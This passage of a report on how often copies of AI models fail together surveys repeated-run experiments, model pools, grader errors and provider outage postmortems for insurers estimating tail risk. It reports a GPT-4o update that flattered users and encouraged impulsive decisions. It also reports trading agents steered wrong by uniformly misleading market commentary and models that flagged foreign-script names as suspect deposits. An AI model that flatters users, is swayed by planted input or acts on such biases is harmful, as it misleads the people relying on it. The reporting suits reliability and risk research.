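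Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, explain the standard method. They work for RiskSpectrum, which sells software for such analyses. In a group of three pumps, the first pump fails if it breaks down on its own, if a shared cause hits it and one other pump, or if a shared cause hits all three. In the widely used alpha factor model, αₖ is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly k components. For a group of m components, each with total failure probability p, the probability of a shared event that hits k particular components is

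cₖ = p × k αₖ / ( C(m−1, k−1) × (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ) )

For example, let p be 1%, and let 95% of events involve one pump, 3% two and 2% all three. The probability of an event that hits all three is then 0.056%, about 560 times the probability that all three would fail independently.

This method makes the common shock explicit, but it requires as many parameters as any other exchangeable law. For 100 copies, it needs p and 99 independent values of α. Engineers estimate these values from operating records. Bäckström and colleagues report that many common-cause failures in one international database were traced to operation and maintenance. One version of the model separates failures by cause, but a lack of suitable data limits its use.

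Engineers can also use the model to update an estimate after one component fails. If the first pump is down for an unknown reason, there is a 5.6% probability (c₃/p) that a cause common to all three pumps is responsible. If the other pumps then pass a test, engineers can rule out the shared cause and return to the ordinary estimates. An operator who finds one failed copy could reason the same way, but the test of the other copies would have to include the inputs that made the first one fail.

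The formula assumes that every component in the group has the same p. Bäckström and colleagues describe an alternative, the Basic Parametric Model, in which analysts enter the probabilities of shared events directly. In this model, each component can have its own total failure probability, but every set of k components still has the same chance of a shared event.

In theory, the alternative also allows a component to belong to several groups, such as one for its design and another for its maintenance schedule, but RiskSpectrum's software does not yet support this. An AI copy would need to belong to several groups whenever the firm using it shares a prompt template with some firms and a cloud region with others.

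## Experiments that run one AI model many times

A researcher can give an AI model the same input a hundred times in an afternoon and count the failures. Nuclear engineers who want to learn how often three pumps fail together have to wait for pumps to break. Several groups have run such experiments on AI models since 2025, mostly to learn how far to trust a single test score. Their records are also useful for studying joint failure, because separate runs of one model on one input are in effect copies of the model handling that input on the same occasion.

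### From repeated runs to a mixing distribution

Suppose a researcher runs an AI model T times on each of n inputs. Each run picks its words at random from the probabilities the model computes, so two runs on the same input can differ. No run has access to another's output, so failures on a given input are close to independent, each with the same probability Q, and Q is higher for harder inputs. The distribution of Q across inputs is the mixing distribution in de Finetti's formula, where each input is one occasion.

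Repeated runs on the same input are only approximately independent when the AI model uses tools. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists rate limits, slow web services and the grading program among the things that vary between runs. Runs made in the same hour may share a slow web service as well as the input.

The share of failed runs on an input estimates its Q, but the estimate is noisy when there are few runs. If Q is one half on every input and T is 3, the observed shares will still range from 0 to 1. It is safer to count the pairs of runs that both fail and calculate ρ from that count and p, as an auditor can do with pairs of copies.

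Mustahsan and colleagues show that a researcher with a fixed budget can measure average accuracy most precisely by using as many inputs as possible. In their example, spreading 400 runs over 100 inputs instead of ten lowers the standard error by 68%. But estimating ρ takes at least two runs per input, because a single run per input yields only p.

In practice, copies in a fleet rarely all receive the same input. Suppose two copies receive the same input with probability s, and otherwise draw inputs separately from the same fixed mix. Both then fail with probability s × E[Q²] + (1 − s) × p², so their failure correlation is s × ρ. If runs on one input have a correlation of 0.6 but copies at two firms share an input only 1% of the time, the correlation between those copies is 0.006. Repeated runs are therefore mainly useful for estimating what happens when many copies receive the same problem,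 such as a document from a common supplier.

### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied failures on problems that AI models almost always get right. They turned nine word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 inputs from each. They ran three small AI models on these inputs and stored 16 runs per input for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 40 for gpt-oss-20b and 32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

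For each input, Kim and colleagues drew between 4 and 24 answers from the stored runs and took the most common one. They counted the input as a failure if that answer was wrong or if there was a tie. They looked at which names and numbers the failed inputs contained. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 86% of Qwen's failures had a 1 in the ratio of sugar to water. Qwen tended to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason on these inputs. In a problem about fruit harvests, 81% of Gemini's failures had a field size of 35.

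Kim and colleagues used the total variation distance to measure how concentrated the failures were. For each changeable part of a template, they found the values with more than an even share of the failures and added up the excess. The distance is 0 if failures are spread evenly and 59/60, or about 0.983, if they all fall on one of 60 values.

Gemini reached exactly that figure on the harvest problem with votes of 16 runs. In nearly every failure, the number of fruits per hectare or square yard was 43, one of 60 possible values, and the field size was 35, one of nine. The multiplication 35 × 43 therefore caused nearly all the failures. It appears in one input in 540. Since the overall failure rate was 0.095%, about half the votes on those inputs must have failed. Two separate votes on the same input would then have a failure correlation of at least 0.51.

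Other failures were more scattered. On a problem about popcorn, Gemini failed on 2.6% of inputs, and the largest distance was only 0.21. Failures were more concentrated when more runs were included in the vote, because voting removes errors that occur in only a few runs and keeps those that recur. Single runs, which are closer to what most copies do in practice, would show less concentration than these figures suggest.

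Copies of one AI model in different firms may meet the same problem in different documents. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case, though its main aim was to measure how well AI models assist mortgage lenders. The researchers collected 47 questions from users of a working loan assistant, such as which deposits count as large. For each question and desired answer, they generated two versions of the applicant's bank statement and loan application. Over three trials, they recorded how often an AI model got the second version wrong, depending on whether it got the first right.

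| AI model | Error rate | Second wrong, if first wrong | Second wrong, if first right | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6% | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.0% | 61.3% | 10.9% | 5.6 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.5% | 84.8% | 17.6% | 4.8 | 0.67 |
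| Kimi K2.6 | 39.5% | 73.5% | 17.3% | 4.3 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 | 0.58 |

The ratio ranges from 3.0 to 10.7, whereas independent errors would give 1. It is a poor guide to failure correlation because it depends heavily on the error rate. Mistral and GPT-5.5 have very different ratios mainly because Mistral is wrong three times as often. The two models have almost the same value in the last column, which equals ρ if both versions are equally hard.

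Toles and colleagues conclude that most errors come from false beliefs that the AI model applies consistently. Their reading of Gemini's mistakes partly supports this, since one mistake was to assume that all wire transfers are international. But the ratio alone cannot establish it, because an AI model that answers easy questions correctly and guesses at random on hard ones would also have a ratio above 1. The distinction does not matter for ES, because both kinds of error raise the failure rate of every copy that is given a hard question.

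A separate test in the same study shows that a small feature of an input can affect every run. Toles and colleagues added deposits to the bank statements and asked seven AI models which could be of foreign origin. When the sender had an Arabic, Hindi or Chinese name in its original script, four of the seven models flagged the deposit in all 120 tests. With English personal names, the seven flagged 15.7% of deposits on average.

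### Outcomes that vary from run to run

Even when failures cluster on certain inputs, they may not occur on every run. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and software tasks that take about 20 rounds of tool use each. The records cover 22 AI models with three runs per task. Of the 2,286 pairs of AI model and task with all three runs, 1,485 failed every time and 286 succeeded every time. Of the other 515, 267 succeeded once and 248 succeeded twice.

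Overall, 76% of runs failed. If the runs had been independent at that rate, about 1,240 pairs would have had mixed outcomes, more than twice the actual number. The counts imply a ρ of 0.58. Some of this correlation comes from differences between AI models, because a weak one fails on nearly every task, so ρ for a typical single AI model may be different.

Lee studied why the same AI model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used and called this the canonical path. Successful runs followed this path more closely than failed runs of the same AI model, but the gap was undetectable in the first half of the task and became clear only near the end. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Small random differences early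 in a run can therefore grow, so copies can diverge more on long tasks.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how AI agents' behavior varied over ten runs on each of 19 tasks. The agents followed similar sequences of tools, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale up to 1. They were less consistent in details such as search terms and date formats, where similarity was 0.69.

An operator can reduce failures that vary between runs. Lee estimates that if an operator checked runs three-quarters of the way through and restarted the third that had strayed furthest from the canonical path, the success rate of that third would rise by 8.8 percentage points. Restarts would do little for the pairs that fail every time, which account for 85% of all failures.

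### A correlation that depends on the questions

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports the highest correlation between runs of one AI model in this literature. Chen took nine answers per question from the best AI model in a pool on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and found an error correlation of 0.80. The correlation between six different AI models of similar accuracy was 0.42. If an AI model fails on 15% of questions and the correlation between its runs is 0.80, a second run has an 83% chance of failing on a question that the first run failed.

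Mustahsan and colleagues report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between questions. It equals ρ when every outcome is either a success or a failure. They ran most AI models 64 times per question on GAIA, which has 165 questions for AI assistants, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests the retrieval of facts from several documents. They regard a high value as a sign of reliability because it means that an AI model's results are repeatable. For an insurer, a high value would be worse, because at a given p it means that copies are more likely to fail together.

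In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b each of 100 arithmetic problems twice. Each problem came after about 63,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text, with an instruction at the very top to end the response with a line in a fixed format. The model left out the line both times on nine problems and once on 33, which implies a much lower ρ of 0.13.

| Experiment | What two runs have in common | ρ |
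|---|---|---|
| Chen, best AI model | Question | 0.80 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | Question | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | Question | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Toles and colleagues, seven AI models | Question, with different documents | about 0.50 to 0.73 |
| Lee, 22 AI models pooled | Task | 0.58 |
| Anchan and Sen, missing answer line | Problem and length of text | 0.13 |

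These figures depend on the mix of test inputs as well as the AI model. Suppose a model with fixed weights never fails on easy inputs, fails half the time on borderline ones and always fails on impossible ones. On a test of only borderline inputs, every input has the same Q, so ρ is 0. On a test of half easy and half impossible inputs, ρ is 1. On a test with nine easy inputs for every borderline one, p is 5% and ρ is 0.47.

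On GAIA, the same version of GPT-4o, with web search, had a ρ of 0.56 on the easiest of three levels, 0.66 on the middle one and 0.30 on the hardest, where it succeeded only 6.6% of the time. Mustahsan and colleagues note that a low ρ can result from either an inconsistent AI model or questions of similar difficulty.

The results also depend on temperature, which controls how often an AI model picks a next word other than the most likely one. Toles and colleagues set it to 1 wherever they could, and Anchan and Sen set it to 0.7. A firm that runs its copies at a temperature near zero should expect a higher ρ on shared inputs, because the copies come closer to always failing or always succeeding on each input.

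### Fitting a beta distribution

Extrapolating from a few runs per input to a large number of copies requires assuming a form for the mixing distribution. Most recent work uses the beta distribution, as credit analysts often do. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted it to predict pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. One minus pass@k is the probability that all k attempts fail. Its average over problems is E[Q^k], the k-th moment of the mixing distribution, so their method also predicts how often k copies would all fail on a shared input.

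They fitted the two parameters directly to the counts of successes and failures and spent more runs on the problems with the fewest successes. To check the predictions, they used 10,000 recorded attempts on each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and harmful requests. For k between 10 and 1,000, the beta distribution gave better predictions than the earlier methods they tested, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

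Other researchers have adapted the approach. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits a beta distribution to each AI model's success rates on 57 problems, then updates it with the results on each problem. If the fitted parameters are a and b, a problem with u successes in m attempts gets the distribution Beta(a + u, b + m − u). *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) predicts each question's success rate and uses the beta distribution for the remaining uncertainty. It estimates the parameters from ten runs on each of 1,400 questions and tests them on 1,387 others. An operator could use such a forecast to identify, before running any copies, some of the inputs on which they are likely to fail together.

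The beta distribution builds in a strong assumption about the tail, however. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives that if success rates have a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then for large k

P(all k runs fail) ≈ Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × k^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function. This falls towards zero as k grows. If some inputs make every run fail, the true probability levels off at the share of such inputs, and no beta distribution can reproduce that.

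Lee's counts cover only three runs per pair, so they reveal little about how often a much larger number of runs would all fail. A beta distribution with the same p and ρ predicts that 1,476 pairs fail all three runs, close to the actual 1,485. But another distribution fits the counts exactly. Under it, 61% of pairs always fail, 9% never fail, and the remaining 30% fail on 52% of runs. The probability that 100 runs all fail is about 36% under the beta distribution and 61% under the other. For 10,000 runs, it falls to 17% under the beta distribution but stays at 61% under the other.

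Kazdan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data their estimate converges to the best-fitting beta distribution, and they note that this distribution's predictions may still differ from the true values. Good predictions up to k = 1,000 are evidence for the beta distribution on their benchmarks, but don't rule out a small group of inputs on which every copy fails.

### The chance that most copies fail

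Anchan and Sen study when it helps to run an AI model many times and take a majority vote, without assuming a form for the distribution of Q. With a large number of runs, the vote fails on the inputs where Q is above one half, so no amount of voting can bring the error rate below the share of such inputs. Kim and colleagues' harvest problem shows this limit, as Gemini's failure rate fell from 0.87% with votes of four runs to 0.13% with eight, but only to 0.095% with sixteen.

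If p is below one half, the probability that most of a large number of copies fail satisfies

P(Q > 1/2) ≤ ρp(1−p) / ( ρp(1−p) + (1/2 − p)² )

This is Cantelli's inequality again. For p = 5.5% and ρ = 0.12, which Anchan and Sen chose for illustration, the probability that most copies fail is at most 3.1%. They compare this limit with the probability under a distribution in which all copies give the same result with probability ρ and otherwise fail independently, which is ρ × p, or 0.7%. The bound leaves the exact value open, but if one long run of the AI model would still fail more than 3.1% of the time, a vote over enough shorter runs is better, whatever the form of the dependence.

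How many copies fail beyond one half also matters to an insurer, so the table adds the 99% ES for a large fleet in which all copies face the same input.

| Law with p = 5.5% and ρ = 0.12 | Probability that most copies fail | 99% ES, share of fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8% of copies fail on 33% of inputs, none on the rest | 0% | 17% |
| Beta distribution | 0.2% | 44% |
| Anchan and Sen's common shock | 0.7% | 68% |
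| 84% fail on 1% of inputs, 4.7% on the rest | 1.0% | 84% |
| Just over half fail on 3.1% of inputs, 4.1% on the rest | 3.1% | 50% |

The top row has the lowest possible ES for this p and ρ, and the fourth row has the highest, 84%. The law that maximizes the chance of a majority failing has a lower ES than the common shock, because it never makes much more than half the fleet fail at once. A test of whether voting works therefore does not rank fleets by tail risk.

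### What benchmark inputs leave out

Researchers choose benchmark inputs for their difficulty, variety or ease of grading. Kim and colleagues gave every combination of values equal weight, so 35 × 43 appeared once in 540 inputs. An employer who pays 35 workers 43 dollars an hour might need to calculate 35 × 43 every week. If the error carries over from fruit to wages, the employer's failure rate would be hundreds of times the benchmark rate.

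An experiment may miss rare kinds of input. Even if GAIA's 165 questions were a random sample of real use, a type of task that makes up 1% of use would have a 19% chance of being absent, and running each question 64 times would not change that. Kazdan and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each problem, so they could not measure success rates below one in 10,000. Kim and colleagues saw no failures in about 100,000 inputs for nine of their 27 combinations of AI model and template. They left those nine out of their analysis of clustering, so we do not know whether the rarest failures are concentrated or scattered.

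A harder problem is that an experiment holds most circumstances fixed. In a fleet that handles thousands of different inputs a day, hard and easy ones largely average out, so a correlation of 0.8 between runs on one question is little help in predicting how the failure rate changes from day to day. Those changes depend on conditions that affect all the inputs at once, such as a new release or a change in the surrounding software.

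Anchan and Sen ran the same arithmetic problems with different amounts of irrelevant text in front of them. The AI model never left out the required answer line in 200 runs with about 100 tokens in total, but it left the line out of 51 answers (25.5%) with 63,000 tokens. The number was still right in 47 of those answers, but a program that looks for the answer line would reject all 51.

Suppose a software fault fills every copy's input with that much text on 1% of days. About a quarter of the fleet would fail on those days even if every copy had a different problem, and the 99% ES would be 25.5%. A researcher who tested only short inputs would estimate the ES as zero, no matter how many problems and runs the test included.

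## Experiments on groups of agents and pools of different models

An insurer's clients use many different AI models, so the insurer also needs to know how often different models fail together. Chen, who found a correlation of 0.80 between runs of one model, tested whether pairwise correlations can predict how often all the models in a pool fail at once. In June 2026, Chen reported that 67 models from 21 providers had all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. This was 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations implied.

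Chen withdrew the result in September. The project's web page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), reports that an audit traced all 17 joint failures to errors in the evaluation. The test is still worth following because those errors produced the same statistical pattern that a common shock would.

### Predicting joint failure from pairs

Chen used the one-factor Gaussian copula of CreditMetrics, with AI models in place of borrowers and questions in place of years. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the same copula for language model errors.

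This copula uses the latent correlation r, which is higher than the correlation ρ between the 0/1 outcomes. In Chen's original data, ρ averaged 0.53 and r averaged 0.78. An analyst who used 0.53 for r would predict that all 67 models fail together on 0.16% of questions, and would conclude that joint failure was 32 times as common as expected. With the correct r, the prediction was 2.1%, so joint failure was only about 2.5 times as common as expected. Giving each of the 2,211 pairs of models its own latent correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

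Chen also drew random subsets of the pool. For two AI models the copula was exact, since it was fitted to pairs, but the gap widened steadily as the subsets grew. A common shock would have this effect. With shock probability s and background failure rate b, the common-shock law gives

P(all m fail) = s + (1 − s) × bᵐ

which levels off at s as m grows. Under a Gaussian copula with r below 1, the same probability falls towards zero.

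Although there were only 17 events, chance was an unlikely explanation because Chen's 90% interval for the ratio of actual to predicted joint failures ran from 1.7 to 3.4. The pattern showed that something was making all 67 AI models fail, but not whether the cause lay in the models, in a few extraordinarily hard questions or in the marking.

### Seventeen questions that nobody could pass

Grading errors made every AI model appear to fail 17 of the 330 questions. On 16 of them, the reference answer was in a form such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", which the grading program could not match to any response. The other case was a truncated answer. After the audit, every question had a correct response from at least one model. The highest score in the pool rose from 83.6% to 98.8%, so the faulty grading had affected many more questions than those 17.

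If no response can match a question's reference answer, every AI model will fail that question, which makes it a common shock in the recorded data. The failure can also cause a real loss if a firm's software acts on the checker's verdict. For example, a payment system that rejects every correctly read invoice because of a formatting rule will stop payments at all the firms that use it.

Errors by automatic graders are common enough to distort any estimate of rare joint failures. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these graders. In one, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) on MATH-500, the benchmark behind Chen's mathematics result. Another study found that such mistakes cluster, with an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part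 of this.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four AI models unanimously gave an answer that was marked wrong on six of 198 science questions. Two of those six answers were correct but written differently from the reference answer. On a third question, all four models gave an enthalpy per mole where the reference gave it per gram, which the study counts as a real error. The four models were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics questions.

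The audit also overturned a finding that suggested open-ended tasks were more prone to joint failure than multiple-choice ones. Chen had posed science questions from the GPQA benchmark with and without answer options. All the AI models got the same 10 of 79 free-response versions wrong, but there was no multiple-choice question that they all got wrong. Most of those ten questions made no sense without their options. Among 54 questions that do make sense without options, there is none that every model gets wrong in either format. If an answer counts as correct only when all five AI judges accept it, every model fails on four of the free-response versions.

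AI models that don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may not guess at random. If they did, each would be right a quarter of the time on a four-option question, and a large pool would rarely fail together because at least one model would nearly always be right by luck. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 AI models answered legal multiple-choice questions, and those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 failed on 1.6% of the questions.

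### Nine AI models and three joint failure laws

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a better test of whether pairs predict joint failure. Nine AI models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people, so differences in format could not cause false failures. All nine models disagreed with the majority on 51 items, and all nine agreed with it on 290.

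The average failure rate was 32.5%, and the average correlation between pairs was 0.391. We can put these two numbers into the joint failure laws from earlier sections and compare the results with Kohli's counts.

| Joint failure law with p = 32.5% and, except in the first row, ρ = 0.391 | Items on which all nine fail | Items on which none fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.04 | 29 |
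| Beta mixture | 47 | 288 |
| One-factor Gaussian copula | 50 | 283 |
| Common-shock law | 158 | 116 |
| Kohli's data | 51 | 290 |

Both smooth laws fit to well within sampling error, but the common-shock law is far off. With a smooth law, p and ρ were enough to predict how often all nine of these AI models would fail.

The result is of little help for ES because all nine fail together on about 5% of items. The worst 1% therefore consists entirely of total failures, and the 99% ES is 100% under all three dependent laws. The choice between laws matters when failures are rare, but the data there are too thin to check it. A shock with a probability of one in 200 would add only about five items to the 51, too few to notice. The same shock could not occur in an AI model with p = 0.3%, because its probability would exceed the total failure rate, but a shock half as likely would add about 25 percentage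 points to the 99% ES.

Kohli expresses the correlation ρ as an effective number of independent votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is 2.18 for this panel. Adding more similar AI models cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. For runs of one AI model with Chen's correlation of 0.80, the limit is 1.25.

Kohli also tested whether the items that divided human annotators explained the joint failures. Grouping items by human disagreement accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting, so an auditor can't substitute human disagreement for the shared failure rate Q. More than half of the unanimous errors involved a false verdict of contradiction, although contradiction was the right answer for only 16.5% of items.

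Correlations differ widely between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation must come from the events, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong. Human forecasters face surprises too, but the study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among them.

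### From a pool to a fleet of copies

Chen's corrected count of zero joint failures is little evidence of how often identical copies fail together. A pool of different AI models can all fail on a question only if the best model gets it wrong. The best model in Chen's pool got about four of the 330 questions wrong, so the pool could have had at most about four joint failures.

Suppose a fleet consists only of copies of that best AI model, and all of them receive the same question. Chen ran the pool at temperature 0, where repeated runs mostly give the same answer. If they always did, the whole fleet would fail on each of the four questions. Those four are 1.2% of the questions, so the 99% ES would be 100% of the fleet, even though the mixed pool had no joint failures.

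Even for the pool, a count of zero out of 330 does not rule out a substantial shock. The 95% upper limit on the shock's probability is 0.9%, and at that probability it would account for nine-tenths of the worst 1% of questions.

Copies in different firms usually receive different inputs. The most relevant experiment for this case is in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026). Ali had small AI models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, answer a set of questions 30 to 100 times and looked for groups of questions that went right or wrong in the same passes through the set. If each pass represents a day and each question represents a different firm's input, such a group would mean that the firms' copies are right or wrong on the same days.

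Ali calculated the correlations between questions and compared the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix with the value expected by chance. In all 12 runs in which every answer had its own random seed, the test detected no correlation beyond chance. In the three runs in which all questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples, the eigenvalue was far above the chance level. One model, Llama-3-8B, copied the answer letters of the examples, so a given set of examples helped on some questions and hurt on others.

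A prompt that changed from pass to pass produced shared bad days, but identical weights alone did not. Many firms could be exposed in the same way if they use a prompt template that one supplier keeps revising.

The test can miss weak correlations between failures. In simulations based on Llama-3-8B, it always detected a correlation of about 0.025 spread over many questions, but with the smaller number of usable questions for Qwen2.5-7B, it detected that correlation only 47% of the time. For a large fleet with p = 1%, the 99% ES at that correlation could be anywhere from 3.5% to 16.7%, compared with 1% for independent failures. The test also usually missed a factor that affected only nine questions.

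### The variance floor

Failures are not the only behaviour that copies share. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, study AI agents that trade in a simulated market, where each action is a quantity to buy or sell. They split an action into a corrective part, proportional to the gap between the asset's fair value and its price, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and average pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average over N agents is

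(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks toward zero as more agents join the market, leaving the floor ρσ². The variance of the failing share S/N splits the same way, with σ² = p(1 − p).

To estimate the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven AI models 64 scenarios that varied the fair-value gap, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They used regression to estimate each model's corrective part, then measured how the remainders correlated across models. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48. They averaged five runs per scenario, which removes some random variation, so two agents acting on single runs would be less correlated.

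More capable pairs had more highly correlated remainders, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. But the 21 pairs come from only seven AI models, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) did find that family mattered among 15 open-weight AI models judging false claims. Using classifiers that read the AI models' internal activations, they found an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The rate at which both models in a pair accepted a false claim was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, because it also depends on how often each model errs.

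Ross and colleagues' framework explains why mixing AI models has a limited effect. They divide the remainder into three uncorrelated parts: one shared by all agents of a family, with variance σₐ², one that comes from the common environment, with variance σₚ², and one that is the agent's own. In a large population divided equally between k families, the floor is

σₚ² + σₐ²/k

For example, if σₐ² is 0.3 and σₚ² is 0.2, the floor is 0.5 for one family and 0.26 for five, and adding more families cannot bring it below 0.2. In the simulated market, the environmental part came mainly from agents starting with identical portfolios, so they ran out of cash or stock at similar times.

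ES can vary widely for fixed p and ρ, so a floor on the variance is not a floor on ES. Ross and colleagues tested the variance floor only in groups of up to eight drawn from their seven AI models, and they describe tests with larger populations as an important next step.

### Trading agents that read the same commentary

Ross and colleagues simulated markets with a single asset over 100 rounds to see how correlated behaviour affects prices. The asset's fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 after another third. The traders were a mix of agents running one AI model and noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The price moved with the average net order. Ross and colleagues measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the fair value.

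When the agents received an accurate but noisy signal of the fair value, the tracking error fell steadily as agents replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This ranking matched how much each model traded for a given gap. The agents' similarity did no harm here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

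In another set of simulations, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, the agents still did better than noise traders. When all eight pieces stated that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30%, the tracking error in a market with only agents was five to seven times that in a market with only noise traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards fair value dropped from 100% to 68% for the Gemini agents, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

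The size of this effect depends largely on the design. The commentary told agents to trade on a lower estimate, and an agent that fully believed it would have valued the asset 20% to 23% too low. Each condition also had only three simulations. Since the commentary misled all three AI models separately, mixing them would probably not have protected the market.

The experiment also does not show how often such commentary would occur, which ES depends on. Suppose noise traders alone produce a daily loss of 1, and AI agents reduce it to 0.5 on ordinary days but raise it to 6 on the 0.5% of days when they read misleading commentary. The average loss falls from 1 to 0.53, while the 99% ES rises from 1 to 3.25. A record of ordinary days would show only the improvement, and a correlation estimated from those days would not apply to the days that determine ES.

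### Shared algorithms, data and base models

Insurers have begun to measure such links themselves. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), written by employees of the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, examines three things that separately built systems may have in common.

One source of correlated errors was the training data. When Li and colleagues trained different algorithms on the same house-price records, all the errors were positively correlated, and similar algorithms had the most similar errors. The errors of three common methods for tabular data (random forests, XGBoost and generalized additive models) had correlations above 0.7 with one another. Correlations were also widespread among language models fine-tuned on the same financial news, more so than among a set of image classifiers. For these classification tasks,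 the researchers measured correlation with φK, which cannot replace the ρ in our formulas.

They also trained eight XGBoost systems on the house-price data, leaving out a different variable each time. Omitting the number of rooms, the age of the housing, the population or the number of households made little difference, because the predictions depended mostly on location and income. So two firms that each add their own data to a public dataset may still make nearly the same errors.

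The third case, a shared base model, seems closest to a fleet of copies, but the experiments compared base models' average errors across datasets and didn't test whether copies fail together. Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight image models on four datasets and found that a base model with a low average error on one dataset usually had a low average error on the others. For text, the correlation was weaker for a news-sorting task than between tasks such as judging sentiment and emotion. Each correlation is based on only eight base models.

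Two systems' average error rates can rise and fall together when the base model changes, even if the systems fail independently on any given base model. This correlation matters to an insurer that writes a policy before the provider releases its next base model, because the insurer doesn't yet know how good that model will be.

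## Failures in deployment and how insurers estimate the tail

AI providers publish reports on some of their own failures. These reports are the closest thing insurers have to a loss record, because they involve real customers, servers and releases. Each report covers one incident and usually gives far more detail on the cause than on who lost what.

### Four failures

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to a new version of its AI model GPT-4o. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. That night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people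 were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Every copy of GPT-4o in ChatGPT therefore ran the faulty version for a weekend. OpenAI did not say what share of conversations went wrong, but many requests contain little for an AI model to flatter. The update is best described as raising the shared failure rate Q for several days, not as a common shock.

Six weeks later, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers, which run its AI models, from the network. OpenAI reported that error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API, which other firms' software uses to access the models. The worst period lasted six hours, and full recovery took more than fifteen. Copies of the models failed as a group because their servers went offline together, which left too little capacity for the traffic.

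Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that reached only some servers in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service the peak was only 0.18%. The other two faults occurred only on servers with Google's TPU chips. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could discard the most probable next word.

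In the fourth case, on 12 February 2026, a routine deployment deleted a configuration file that OpenAI's servers needed to route requests. OpenAI (2026) reports that successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35% in the first five minutes. Users and programs retried their failed requests, which added to the traffic. Other clusters of servers worked normally, and the fault cleared within 20 minutes.

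| Failure | Share affected | Duration | How copies failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | All GPT-4o conversations in ChatGPT exposed, share harmed unknown | About four days | Singly, at a higher shared rate |
| OpenAI server update, June 2025 | Up to about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests | 15 hours | In a group |
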